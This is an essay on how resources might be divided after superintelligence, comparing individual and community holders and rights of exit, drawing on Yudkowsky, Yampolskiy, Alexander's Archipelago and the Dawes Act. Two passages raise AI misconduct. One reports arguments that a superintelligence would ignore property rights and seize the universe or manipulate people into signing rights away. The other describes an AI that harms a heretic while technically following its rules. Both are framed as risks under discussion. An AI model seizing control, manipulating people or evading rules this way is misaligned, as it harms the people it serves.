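# Individuals or communities as the holders of shares, and guaranteed rights of exit

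## Dividing resources among people, and the question of who holds them

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many people who take the idea seriously expect such a system to open up resources well beyond Earth, eventually perhaps whole galaxies. If it does what people ask, someone has to decide whose wishes it carries out, because many of the things people want are incompatible. Writers on advanced AI have given two broad answers. The superintelligence could combine everyone's values into a single goal and pursue it everywhere. Or people could divide the resources into shares, with a different holder deciding how each is used.

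Dividing resources means people don't have to agree on one plan for everything, but it also brings back a much older problem from political philosophy. If a share goes to a community instead of a person, the community may use it in ways that some members hate, or use it against them. The usual remedy is a right to leave, and philosophers have argued for decades over how much that right helps.

### Combining everyone's values

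The best-known early proposal for a single goal is coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the kind of people they hope to be, and would act where those wishes agree. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, so a helpful AI would predict what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to make the same kind of prediction for all of humanity on much harder questions, including moral ones that nobody yet knows how to ask.

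Agreement, in Yudkowsky's sense, depends on how many people want something and on how strongly and clearly they want it. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI would also need wider agreement to steer humanity into one particular future than to rule one out. Both rules would give a determined minority some protection. They are only a sketch, though. In the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted them from parts of the starting design to features of a world he would like to live in, and he said the text was already obsolete when he published it.

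Where the improved wishes still conflict, Yudkowsky recommended caution. The AI should leave options open where humanity has not yet decided, and if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. That may be the right behaviour for an uncertain AI, but it leaves open what to do with the resources that people disagree about.

In *Personal Universes*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) splits the problem of giving an AI human values into learning what each person values, merging the results, and building a system that acts on the merged values. He considers merging the hardest part. He takes centuries of moral philosophy as evidence that nobody can merge people's moral preferences without sacrificing some people's interests. He also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group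 ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Arrow's theorem concerns only rankings, so it does not rule out methods that also measure how much people care, as Yudkowsky's would. Yampolskiy proposes to avoid merging by giving each person a separate simulated universe.

### Dividing instead

Some disagreements look much easier to resolve when resources are divided among the people who disagree. A commenter on Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a civilisation that could either run many things at once and exhaust its usable energy fairly early, or stockpile matter so that fewer things survive into the very distant future. People who care about this choice may never agree, and an average of the two policies might please nobody. If each side holds its own resources, each can follow its own policy. The commenter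 concludes that property rights are what it means for each person to be free to pursue the values they develop.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value that a future could hold. If that is right, dividing resources into separate shares could waste most of them, because each holder would put its share to a use far from the best one. Trade between holders might recover part of the loss.

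The two answers also overlap. Yudkowsky hoped that humanity's combined wishes would choose a small set of background rules rather than optimise every detail of individual lives, so those wishes could themselves favour a division. People who divide everything also still have to agree on some common rules, though on far less than a plan for the whole. Another commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* points out that the sole owner of a galaxy could shut everybody else out and run simulations full of tortured minds there. Other people would mind this a great deal however far away it happened, and the commenter expects them to insist on audits that prove the absence of much suffering and reveal nothing else.

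### Shares and their holders

A *share* is a portion of the divided resources, and its *holder* is the person or body entitled to decide how it is used.

People disagree about whether the right to decide how a share is used should include the right to sell it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the epilogue, many people receive claims on resources in space that they may sell, and some buy up other people's galaxies. A LessWrong post of July 2026, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, objects that the wealthy would end up with these claims, as happened in Russia after 1991, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. The post proposes banning all transfers, including long leases and use as collateral.

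Another open question is how much the size of a share matters. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calculated in *Open Thread 415* that after very large growth, redistributing between 1% and 0.0001% of wealth would keep people without capital as well off as they are today. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* replies, in effect, that today's standard is the wrong measure. It argues that mansions soon stop adding much to a life, but more usable energy allows more years of existence, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Both points can be true, since small shares might abolish poverty as people now know it and still leave enormous differences in what people can do.

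Who holds a share matters in a different way from how large the share is. If an adult holds a share as an individual, she alone decides what to do with it. The holder could instead be a *self-governing community*, meaning a group that makes and enforces rules for its own members on its own share. Naming the community as holder bars outsiders from interfering, but it does not settle who decides inside. The decision might be made by a majority vote, by a council of elders, or by one family's interpretation of the founder's will, and the rest of the universe would treat any of these as the community's decision.

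Some members will lose out under any of these arrangements. An *internal minority* consists of members whose interests or beliefs differ from those the community's rules serve, such as religious doubters in a devout community or women in one run by men. Protecting a community's share can endanger these members, because a rule that keeps outsiders from seizing the community's resources may also keep outsiders from helping them.

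A *right of exit* is supposed to relieve this danger. Its barest form, the *formal right of exit*, lets members leave without anyone forcibly stopping them. It does not by itself give them any resources or anywhere to go, and somebody has to enforce it against a community that would rather keep them.

### A settlement of a thousand people

A hypothetical settlement of 1,000 people is founded with one unit of resources per person. Most of the settlers want to carry out a common project that needs 950 units. One hundred dissenters object to the project, or to the settlement's rules around it, and would rather live some other way.

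The case deliberately leaves out who holds the units. If each settler holds one, the project's supporters have to persuade enough people to contribute. If the settlement holds them all as a single share, its government can commit them to the project even if some settlers object. The people and resources are the same in both versions, but dissenters can withhold their own units in the first and have to ask for them in the second. If dissenters leave, the effect on the project depends on what they may take with them.

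The project's supporters may be acting in good faith to build something that none of them could build alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, even though each person does better for himself by spending on his own interests. Everyone can be better off if they all fund the shared aim, but nobody has a selfish reason to do so alone. A settlement with a binding claim on its members' resources can solve that problem, but the dissenters want to escape that claim.

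### Would a superintelligence honour anyone's share?

All of this assumes that a superintelligence would respect holdings, and many people who write about AI think it would not. In his post of 6 January 2026, Lermen attacked a view he attributed to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others. On that view, property rights survive the arrival of superintelligence, the economy grows enormously, and people who own stock in AI companies can eventually trade it for galaxies.

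Lermen argues that property has always depended on someone's power to defend it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they could. A chief executive who had secretly made a superintelligence loyal to himself would not step down just because his board had a legal right to remove him, and a superintelligence with its own aims would disregard legal rights too. Lermen thinks such a system would keep the universe rather than hand it to the less intelligent species that built it. Even a system that strictly respected property rights could find a way to get people to sign theirs away.

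Alexander, whom Lermen had listed with a "perhaps" among the believers, replied in the first comment. He agreed that the survival of property rights is not obvious and defended it as one scenario worth considering. If the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, he assumes that nobody gets anything. An AI aligned with the moral good itself might redistribute all wealth, but Alexander thinks such alignment is very hard to achieve and says that mainstream research is not working on it. He sees a strong possibility of a duller outcome, in which a superintelligence simply keeps following its "spec", the document in which an AI company sets out how its models should behave, in the spirit the company intended. Under the spec, it would serve users, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board. Government would then develop from what existed before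 superintelligence, and money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge are rich and nobody would have time to organise a revolution.

A reply in the same thread objected that companies wrote these documents for chatbots, and that training a model on a text falls far short of giving it the goals the text describes. Alexander responded that he was describing the case in which humanity survives, so somebody must have found a form of alignment that holds up. That is fair, but his scenario then depends on what Lermen doubts.

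Guive Assadi proposes a way to secure property that relies less on obedience. In *The case for AI property rights* and a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he argues that AIs should own property themselves. They would come to depend on the system of ownership, and each would fear that it might be next if expropriation became normal. Lermen, who had already considered a world of many AIs, grants that they might respect one another's property but sees no reason for them to include humans, who would not be parties to the agreement. Assadi's proposal requires AIs to see robbing humans as a threat to every owner, and it is far from clear that they would. *Dos Capital* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people assume property rights will survive without flagging the assumption.

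This dispute involves two claims. One is that present wealth will carry over, so that today's shareholders would come to own galaxies. The other is that a superintelligence would uphold a division that people deliberately made. Lermen's remark that a well-aligned AI would have no reason to preserve an arbitrary distribution of wealth counts only against the first claim. His argument that the superintelligence would keep everything counts against both. Another commenter on his post thinks that if superintelligence arrives, there is a more than 90% chance that it will ignore property rights, but still finds it natural that a group in joint control of one might split up space and let each member do as they like in their own region, apart from a few prohibitions. The argument over individual and community holders depends only on the second claim, because the choice of holder makes no difference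 if a superintelligence would not uphold any division.

Upholding a right of exit across interstellar distances would require elaborate enforcement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishment from another galaxy could arrive millions of years too late, so every colonising probe should carry a superintelligent enforcer that stays more powerful than anyone in the colony it helps to found. The enforcer would uphold a short universal code: respect property, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical amounts of suffering. People could vote to add prohibitions, but the inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves however they wished. Under that code, the dissenters in the settlement of 1,000 would have a complaint if they held their own units and the majority took them. If the settlement held the units, its government could commit them all to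 the project and stop anyone from leaving, and the enforcer would have no grounds to intervene.

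## Individuals as holders

One reason to give shares to individuals is that an enforcer that only protects property can help the settlement's dissenters if they hold their own shares. Several writers on advanced AI have proposed giving shares to individuals, but they disagree about what each person would receive.

### Universes, utopias and titles to space

Yampolskiy's proposed personal universes separate people most completely. He assumes that some method can already learn each person's values accurately. An AI then builds a simulated universe for every person and keeps adjusting it to what that person would want on reflection. The simulation has to pass what he calls a Universal Turing Test, in which someone inside tries and fails to tell whether her surroundings are synthetic. People could enter as software copies of themselves or keep their biological bodies and have robots look after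 them. He thinks it would probably be best if they forgot that they were in a simulation. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of such universes.

Inside a simulated universe, a user could be a king, a slave or a villain. The other inhabitants could be characters with no inner experience, so no one else would have to be hurt. The user could undo experiences she regretted, and if the AI running her universe failed, the damage would be confined to that universe. Another superintelligence would have to look after the physical world and allocate resources among the simulations. Yampolskiy worries that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the hardware that runs them, and he leaves the security of the arrangement to future work.

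He also allows two or more people to share a universe if they accept a common set of values, although it then fits each person's wishes less well. He says they need a "divorce" option. Sharing a universe is a small case of *pooling*, in which individuals agree to put their separate shares into a common fund.

Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is strictly better for everyone except those who want others to get less of what they value. That exception is larger than it looks, because many people's strongest values are about what happens to others. Someone who wants cruelty to animals to end does not get her wish by living in a universe where she never sees any, and if she has forgotten that other universes exist, she won't know that she failed.

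A looser version, discussed online by AI alignment researchers, gives each person a "private utopia" that is as isolated from the others as she wants. Groups that agree on a common utopia can band together. Its proposer offers it as a lower bound on how well things could go. To reach it, an AI looks for an agreement that everybody prefers to a fallback in which everyone dies. With only one round of bargaining, people could demand control over each other's lives. A majority disgusted by gay sex, for example, might not want it to happen anywhere. So the AI bargains first with edited preferences. For each person, it assumes that everyone else's experiences are already exactly as she would like them, which removes her reason to bargain over their lives. The result becomes the fallback for a second round, which uses people's full preferences. Anyone who wants to change another person's utopia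 must now offer something in return. If Alice and Bob each have something in their utopia that they barely care about and the other finds repugnant, both drop it. The method still gives people reasons to lie about what they want, and the proposer has no perfect fix for that.

In 1986, Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, proposed giving every living human an equal, permanent and transferable share of all the resources in space that nobody yet owns. This distribution would happen only once, on a chosen "Inheritance Day". People would provide for their descendants from their own shares, and different groups could pursue different futures.

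Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revived Drexler's idea for a world with advanced AI in their paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for a 2017 colloquium on catastrophic risk. They argue that an economy serves people who have something to trade. Once machines outdo humans at all work, human skills will earn little or nothing, but capital will earn extraordinary returns, so everyone needs some capital. Redistributing property that people already own provokes opposition, whereas nobody yet owns the resources of space. If people could claim those resources by arriving first, they would waste a great deal on the race to get there.

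Peterson and her co-authors want people to be able to trade these rights. They rely on the Coase theorem, which says that if titles are clear and trading costs nothing, owners will keep trading until no one can gain without someone else losing, regardless of who owned what at the start. But they advise against handing over everything at once because nobody has experience managing property in space. They would release some of each share immediately and hold most of it in trust, as rich parents do for young heirs, to protect people from terrible early mistakes. They admit that nobody knows how to define an equal share when people value the same region differently. Two people can split something by having one divide and the other choose, but that method does not easily extend to billions of people dividing the whole of space.

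### The pooling argument

Communities exist under all three schemes, but only as agreements among individual holders. The case for arranging things this way runs roughly as follows:

1. Only individuals have claims of their own. A community matters because its members' lives matter.
2. People who want a common life can pool their shares.
3. Individual holding therefore loses nothing that communities offer.
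4. Someone who does not want the common life can keep her share out of the pool, so she has protection from the start and does not have to win it by leaving.

Someone could accept the first premise, that communities have no claims of their own, and still think communities make better holders than individuals, just as someone who thinks companies matter only for people's sake may still want companies to own factories. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

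Sarah Constantin's *In Defense of Individualist Culture*, an essay about modern Western life, defends the outlook behind the argument. She describes an individualist environment as one where nobody directly tries to make you do anything. A student who skips her classes may fail, but nobody nags her, and she learns that she has failed from an impersonal letter. Friends who dislike your habits may politely tell you so, then either put up with you or avoid you.

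Critics of this culture say that many people who are left alone end up badly off, because they fall into whatever defaults surround them. Constantin replies that people are harder to mould than the critics assume. Personality is substantially heritable, cults lose many of their members, and Chinese attempts to indoctrinate prisoners of war produced few defections. Psychologists also could not replicate many well-known experiments in which trivial cues seemed to change people's behaviour. One of her readers objects that these results show only that some methods of influence are weak. This objection seems largely right, because a community that controls someone's job and most of her friendships has far more ways to influence her than an experimenter who shows her pictures of money.

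Constantin's argument from fairness supports individual holding more strongly. Free choice harms people who choose badly, while restrictive rules harm people who would have chosen something better than the rules prescribe. She thinks free choice is fairer, and she would rather give capable people a chance to escape than sacrifice them for the sake of people who cope badly with independence. Whether that is fair depends on why people choose badly, since someone who does so because of illness has done nothing to deserve the loss. Constantin concedes that individualist cultures don't guarantee a minimum to people who fail. Equal shares would provide one, so her position is easier to accept in a universe that people have divided equally than in the world she was writing about.

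She also believes that communal projects are worth building, and takes part in several. But she warns anyone starting one that people will "flake a lot", because modern people have options, including quitting. Whipping up enthusiasm or suppressing dissent does not keep them for long. This helps dissenters but counts against the second premise.

### People who never received a share

The fourth step protects only those who have a share to withhold. A private utopia may contain any number of people whom the AI has created for its owner. The proposal forbids the owner from simulating an existing person without consent, but allows her to fill her utopia with low-status people to lord over. They would live on her share and under her rules. The individual holder is then like a community's ruler, and the created people resemble an internal minority with no share of their own.

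*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) also recommends separate individual utopias, with baseline rules against unwanted torture and against using a utopia as a weapon. In the comments, Thomas Cederborg argues that a clever AI could hurt people without breaking such rules. In his example, Bob wishes nobody harm, but he wants an ethical AI to have built his utopia and believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Bob's AI may not torture anyone, and it may create only minds that enthusiastically consent to exist. To punish Steve, a heretic, it designs OldSteve, a person Steve could have become, who believes he has a duty to exist and suffers horribly from causes inside his own mind. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and is horrified.

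Roko suggests a "cosmic block" that would keep one person's AI from knowing that another person exists. He also suggests letting anyone stop a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses, after which both sides' resources are destroyed. Cederborg replies that ten people with modest needs could use this rule to kill nine people they dislike. If everyone has one share, the ten could give up nine of their ten shares to destroy the victims' nine, then live comfortably on the share that remained. Roko admits he has no fully satisfactory answer to the problem of people wanting a say over each other's utopias. He also expects that most people, given the resources, would want a utopia full of other humans with themselves at the top.

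Cederborg's example depends on an unusual AI with unusual instructions, but the problem can arise with any owner who likes being in charge. A rule could grant every created person a share at birth. Creating people would then take a lot of resources, and someone would still have to decide whose share would supply them.

### Where pooling runs into trouble

In the settlement of 1,000, the project needs 950 units, but its 900 supporters hold only 900, so they are 50 short if no dissenter joins. They could try to buy the missing units, perhaps in exchange for a claim on whatever the project produces. The project needs only 50 of the dissenters' 100 units, so the dissenters would compete with each other and the price might stay reasonable. If the project needed all 1,000 units, any dissenter could hold out for an enormous price.

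So the third step is false as it stands. Communities with authority over their members' resources can compel them to contribute, and some projects need that compulsion. A defender of individual holding can reasonably answer that the supporters had no right to the missing 50 units. But a defender who says this concedes that individual holding has a drawback and judges it acceptable.

Suppose the supporters do find 950 units. If contributors may withdraw whenever they like, the project falls short as soon as one of them changes their mind, and over centuries many will. People who foresee this may never contribute. The natural response is a binding contract, under which contributors commit their units for a fixed period or until the work is finished.

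Binding contracts make long projects possible by holding members to their commitments, which recreates part of what the dissenters feared. A woman who signs at 20 and loses faith in the project at 50 is in an internal minority, and the community has a claim on her unit. She did agree to this, unlike many people who may find themselves under a majority's control, and she could have kept back part of her resources. How well she fares depends on the pool's withdrawal rules and on whether the law lets anyone promise irrevocably to stay.

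Other goods exist only if most people take part. A shared day of rest, for example, can collapse when a few shops open and their competitors feel they have to follow. Conditional pledges, in which each person promises to contribute only if enough others promise too, help with some of these goods because nobody risks contributing alone. But they don't remove the temptation to leave the contributing to others when everyone will enjoy the result, which was the difficulty with Forethought's moral public goods.

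Space also helps, because people who want a day of rest can gather on a planet of their own without having to compel anyone else. But abundance doesn't help a person who wants her existing neighbours to keep the custom, including those who would rather not. Scott Alexander has argued against pure individualism partly because some ways of life need more than scattered individual choices. Social status, which matters a great deal to many people, is harder still to provide, because everybody can't outrank everybody else however much space there is. Private utopias can supply it only by creating people to rank below the owner.

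A share protects its holder only while she keeps it. Someone in debt, or under pressure from neighbours to leave, may sell hers cheaply. The ban on transfers in *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* would prevent this, but it would also stop serious pooling, because a contract that commits a share to a joint project for several centuries closely resembles the long leases the ban rules out. Lawmakers could exempt contributions to communities, but a community could then absorb its members' shares by calling every transfer a contribution.

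The trust that Peterson and colleagues propose looks like a better compromise. If people can commit only what the trust has released, someone who pools everything she has at 20 will still receive more at 40. But projects that need a lot of capital early on will have to wait.

### Allotment under the Dawes Act

The United States once replaced community holdings with individual ones on a large scale. In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, which divided Native American reservations into individual parcels, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres, with the largest going to heads of household. The government held each parcel in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not freely sell it, and was then supposed to grant full title, or "fee simple". It offered the "surplus" land left after allotment for sale. The National Library of Medicine's *1887*, a short history of the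 Act, describes the Act's purpose as dissolving tribal lands and leadership and assimilating Native families. Many Americans at the time believed that private property would "civilise" Native Americans.

Tribes resisted allotment, and the government pressured many of them to accept it. The government had allotted 118 of 213 reservations by 1934, when the policy ended, according to *Dawes General Allotment Act*, an encyclopedia entry. Native-held land fell from 138 million acres to 48 million over the same period, according to *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. The encyclopedia entry gives the remaining area as 52 million acres.

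Most of the land the tribes lost never belonged to individual owners, so those numbers don't prove that individual owners sell their land and communities then disappear. FEMA attributes most of the loss to the surplus. The government sold some of this land and paid the tribes for it, and simply opened other tracts. The only figure here for the surplus, 60 million acres, comes from a teaching page, *The Dawes Act*. If that is roughly right, the surplus made up about two-thirds of the 90 million acres lost, leaving about 30 million lost in other ways.

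The surplus is weak evidence about individuals as holders, since a scheme that divided all the land among the members would have left no surplus. It does not favor communal holding either, because the tribes had held this land as communities, and their title did not stop a government determined to break it up.

The other 30 million acres come closer to testing whether holders sell under pressure. Some owners sold after their trust period ended, but swindlers took other parcels. After Congress amended the law in 1906, the Secretary of the Interior could declare an owner "competent" and grant full title, which made the land taxable, as Project 1492 notes. An owner with no cash income might then have had little choice but to sell.

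*Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, another encyclopedia entry, describes conditions that made independence even harder: most allotted land was unsuitable for agriculture, and annual spending on farm equipment was often no more than $10 per person. Owners of land that officials judged unproductive were often forced to lease it out, seldom at a good rent.

Coercion makes the comparison with pooling weaker still. In the pooling argument, people start with individual shares and may combine them, whereas allotment broke up land that tribes already held in common, over their resistance. It then restricted what the new owners could do with their parcels, which must have made it difficult to rebuild a common holding. Officials also often gave close relatives parcels far apart, so even a family that wanted to keep living and farming together could find it impractical.

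Someone who favours communal holding can still draw the limited lesson that, when outsiders are richer and the government is hostile, individual titles give buyers many weak sellers to approach, whereas a tribe with a single title can at least refuse as a body. The acreage totals cannot show how much land people would have kept with good farmland, honest officials and the freedom to reject the whole scheme.

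### What limits on sale cost

The trust restrictions are also evidence about the proposal to protect holders by stopping them from selling. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2021) explain in a policy brief, *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, that governments often impose such limits because they fear that poor owners will sell for too little or against their own long-term interest. The Dawes system also gave households an incentive to prove themselves "competent", because the reward was full title. Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, compare this to a conditional transfer programme aimed at assimilation. An authority that decides when people are ready to control their own property can demand a good deal from them first. A trust for shares in space would carry the same danger unless it released the shares on a set date, regardless of how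 anyone judged the owner.

When the policy ended in 1934, land still in trust stayed there indefinitely, which left neighbouring plots with different titles. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020), the research paper behind the brief, uses this as a natural experiment. It uses satellite images to compare land use on plots that owners could not transfer with land use on immediately neighbouring plots in fee simple. Comparing neighbours helps to rule out differences in soil quality as the explanation. The paper argues that the restrictions lower the value of land, discourage investment and make it harder to borrow, because an owner cannot offer the land as security. *Property rights land use and economic development* (2023), a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, says the research traces effects on economic development up to eight decades later.

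Land use is only part of what matters. If a Native family sold its plot to an outsider who farmed it intensively, the land would look productive in a satellite image, but the tribe would have lost it. A ban on sale may be inefficient and still keep land in the community. The study is good evidence that protection reduces productive land use, but it does not show that this loss outweighed the benefits.

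The restrictions also pooled ownership among heirs who had not chosen to share it. In a preliminary paper, *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2019) explain that the heirs of an original owner share the rent from trust land but must agree almost unanimously before they can sell it or change its use. The number of heirs can grow with each generation, and any one of them may be able to block the rest. The problem also occurs outside reservations. VoxEU, summarising the later research, cites a 1980 estimate that half of all Black-owned land in the rural US South was similar "heir's property". Shares in space that owners could bequeath but not sell would probably create the same problem, unless the law let an heir divide the property or made the others buy her out.

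## Self-governing communities as holders

If a community holds its share as a single body, the holder stays the same as members are born and die, so the share never passes to a growing number of heirs. This makes it easier to plan projects that take longer than a lifetime, such as replanting a forest or settling a distant galaxy.

In the settlement of 1,000, a government that holds every unit can also commit 950 of them to the project without buying any from the dissenters. A rich outsider who wants the settlement's resources has to deal with whoever represents all the members, and can't start with the ones who are in debt.

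Much of the burden falls on dissenters. Once the project has its 950 units, only 50 remain, so even if the government gives all 50 to the 100 dissenters, each gets half of what she would have held as an individual. A council that can refuse a buyer can also accept one, so a bribed council could quickly sell everybody's home. Requiring a very large majority to approve any sale would help, if someone enforces the rule. People born 300 years into a project also inherit a commitment they never agreed to.

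### Why individual liberty might not be enough

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) is an influential defence of self-governing communities. He starts from "atomic individualism", the view that people should live as they like so long as they harm nobody, and that it is no one's job to make them virtuous. He thinks this ignores how much people's surroundings shape their choices. A cigarette billboard doesn't injure or rob the people who drive past it, but if it makes smoking seem normal and more people get cancer as a result, saying that they chose to smoke is a weak reply.

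In his other, smaller example, Alexander was on a diet, but his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of free donuts in the doctors' lounge, and he always ate at least one. He could have asked them to stop, but they probably wouldn't have, and he would have come across donuts somewhere else. He concludes only that telling him he is free not to eat them does nothing to solve his problem, not that bringing in donuts is wrong or should be banned.

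People of all political views worry about indirect harms like these. Alexander notes that some people who once told conservatives to switch off programmes they disliked now object to media they think encourage the objectification of women. He thinks that if evidence of such effects could justify censorship, conservatives would also deserve a hearing for their evidence that close-knit religious communities make people more trusting and reduce violent crime.

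It is hard to decide what a government may prohibit. Under what Alexander calls the Strict Principle of Harm, it may act against little besides violence and theft, so it can't ban the billboard. Under the Loose Principle of Harm, it may also act against complicated, indirect harms, but people can describe almost anything as an indirect harm. Someone could argue for banning gay marriage because he thinks it will spread disease, or for banning religious schools because their pupils might grow up to commit hate crimes. Religious freedom keeps the peace between Catholics and Protestants because they don't first have to settle who is right, whereas the Loose Principle makes everyone's freedom depend on winning arguments that may never end.

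The dilemma is probably less stark than this. Many countries have banned tobacco advertising because of its indirect harms without setting off wars of religion. Alexander partly concedes this, since he thinks the present mixture of the two principles works tolerably for most people. He worries more about the people it doesn't work for, including those who want to live somewhere stricter than a tolerant society allows.

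### The islands and their central government

The essay exists in two versions, both dated 7 June 2014. One, apparently the earlier, introduces the idea through an online role-playing game that Alexander had run. In the other, a wizard shows people the way to an uninhabited archipelago. The full rules for the islands are in the wizard version, which can be read in Slate Star Codex Abridged's copy of *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on a mirror of Alexander's former blog.

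The wizard offers directions and a free galleon to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends to found a self-sustaining colony. Some conservatives start colonies on islands where only wholesome films may be shown, and some campaigners for social justice start colonies on islands where every film must have strong minority characters. Admirers of Ayn Rand live under the Strict Principle of Harm. People who want to lose weight go somewhere that forbids open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge. Communities usually have a charter stating their ideals and system of government, which could be anything from an absolute monarchy to a direct democracy. Only people who agree with a community's ideals are supposed to join.

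The dieters' island gives its members a rule against donuts that they can't easily enforce on themselves alone. A dieter may prefer such a rule to relying on his willpower, but it helps him only if it still binds him on the day he changes his mind. He may leave whenever he likes, but he would have to move to another island to get a donut.

A united government, or UniGov, has authority over all the communities. It forbids them to make war on each other, and they all contribute to a military that stops invasions. UniGov also intervenes when one community harms another. If carbon emissions from some islands threaten to destroy others, it orders the emitters to stop and sends in the military if they refuse. Each community also decides how much contact it has with outside information, and a rule against what Alexander calls "memetic contamination" protects that choice. Nobody may broadcast material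 that objectifies women to an island that wants none, or import televisions to an island whose people reject modern technology.

UniGov also enforces freedom of movement. Alexander imagines a community of conservative Christians in which one couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket and fly to a more welcoming island the next day. If anyone obstructs her or threatens her family, UniGov burns the city and salts its fields. Alexander is obviously exaggerating, but punishing a whole community is a real problem, because it would also harm the daughter's friends and any other dissenters who haven't left yet.

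UniGov also regulates how communities bring up children and taxes some people who leave expensive communities. It runs the capital, a deliberately inoffensive place that accepts everybody, while other communities may turn newcomers away.

Alexander acknowledges that the philosopher Robert Nozick had proposed a similar utopia for libertarians. Conservatives could embrace the islands too, because they make it easy to build close communities around common values. Alexander sees the scheme as liberalism one level up, with communities tolerating each other as individuals do in a liberal society. This change matters greatly for minorities within a community. Religious freedom in a liberal state protects a Catholic from her Protestant neighbours, while in the archipelago it protects a Catholic island from a Protestant one. Someone who becomes a Protestant on the Catholic island is protected only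 by her right to leave. The rule about media doesn't protect her either, because if her government rejects Protestant newspapers, UniGov will stop outsiders from sending them even if she wants to read them.

Many outsiders would mind this on her behalf. Meaningness' *Archipelago politics*, an unfinished page of an online book, says the main ideological obstacle to the scheme is universalism, the idea that meanings must be the same for everyone, everywhere. People who think it wrong to keep newspapers from adults will still mind when another island does it, even if their own island allows newspapers.

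### A ship for a group and a ticket for one person

Ships and land go to groups large enough to found a colony, while an individual gets only transport out. The 100 dissenters in the settlement might qualify for a galleon if they stayed together. If 60 of them want a monastery and 40 want a casino, each group may be too small. Its members would then have to choose among islands other people had designed, or go to the capital. Someone whose ideas appeal to nobody else can never hold a share.

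The size requirement helps keep communities together. In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user EverythingWrongWithSSC predicts that the islands would split until only one or two people lived on each, because people tend to exempt themselves from the rules they favour and anyone facing punishment would leave to start his own island. Under Alexander's rules, he couldn't do so without enough companions to sustain a colony.

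In the same post, the critic also objects to the size requirement, because a self-sustaining community would have to be large to produce the luxuries that people are used to. The critic thinks that this is a very inefficient way to organise work and that people would put up with oppression wherever they could get the goods they needed. This seems a better objection than the one about fraying. A threshold high enough to keep communities from being fragile would leave dissenters with few places to go. Trade between islands would ease the problem, and Alexander's rules don't forbid it, but then the islands need not be self-sustaining and there is less reason for the threshold.

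Technology could weaken it much further. If machines can run a farm and a hospital for one person, that person is a self-sustaining colony. The archipelago would then become a system of individual holders unless UniGov required a minimum population for some other reason. A defender of communities might want such a requirement because a lone settler can't provide herself with neighbours. But she could join a community for that, and it is hard to see why she should be unable to hold anything until she does.

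### Who counts as a community

Population is a crude test, and the role-playing game also required a group to have a coherent philosophy and to apply to the world government for a homeland. Officials could therefore judge which philosophies were coherent, though they seem to have been lenient. Alexander recalls about two dozen players, whose "statelets" included liberal democracies, monastic orders, tribes of violent cannibals and a version of Plato's Republic in a giant underground cave.

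The AI researcher Ben Goertzel designed something similar as a 19-year-old graduate student. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he describes this "Meta-society", in which groups queue for free land and a computer algorithm allocates it to prevent favouritism. If so many people emigrate that a "city-state" becomes too small, it can lose its land to a group in the queue. Leaders of a small city-state therefore have a strong reason to treat members well, but also to make leaving difficult, though Goertzel's rules forbid them to imprison anyone. If 100 people left the settlement of 1,000, the threat of losing land would achieve little, because the remaining 900 would hardly be too few and would keep the land that had supported those who left.

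Goertzel argues that when land and resources are plentiful, the Meta-society is close to the best possible social order, because people who noticed a much better one could organise their city-states that way. He acknowledges loopholes in this argument. One is that people need to know about the alternatives, and he found no answer to city-states that brainwash their inhabitants. He rejected guaranteeing citizens free access to media because he thought it would interfere too much with the city-states' freedom. Another difficult case he mentions is a city-state that lets in no outside information and strips anyone who crosses its border of citizenship. The central government could at least run some city-states for people who have nowhere else to go.

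Any neutral test will also admit groups that most people detest. Alexander accepts that white separatists would get their own communities under his scheme. He answers the objection that the United States has already tried segregation by saying that a white-controlled government divided the resources, and that white people took what they wanted from black communities. In the archipelago, wealthier communities would pay taxes to support poorer ones, and a strong central government would prevent any community from hurting another. He concludes that completely separate communities could not, by definition, oppress each other. Even if that is right, it does not help a member of the separatist community who wants to marry an outsider.

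### Who speaks for the community

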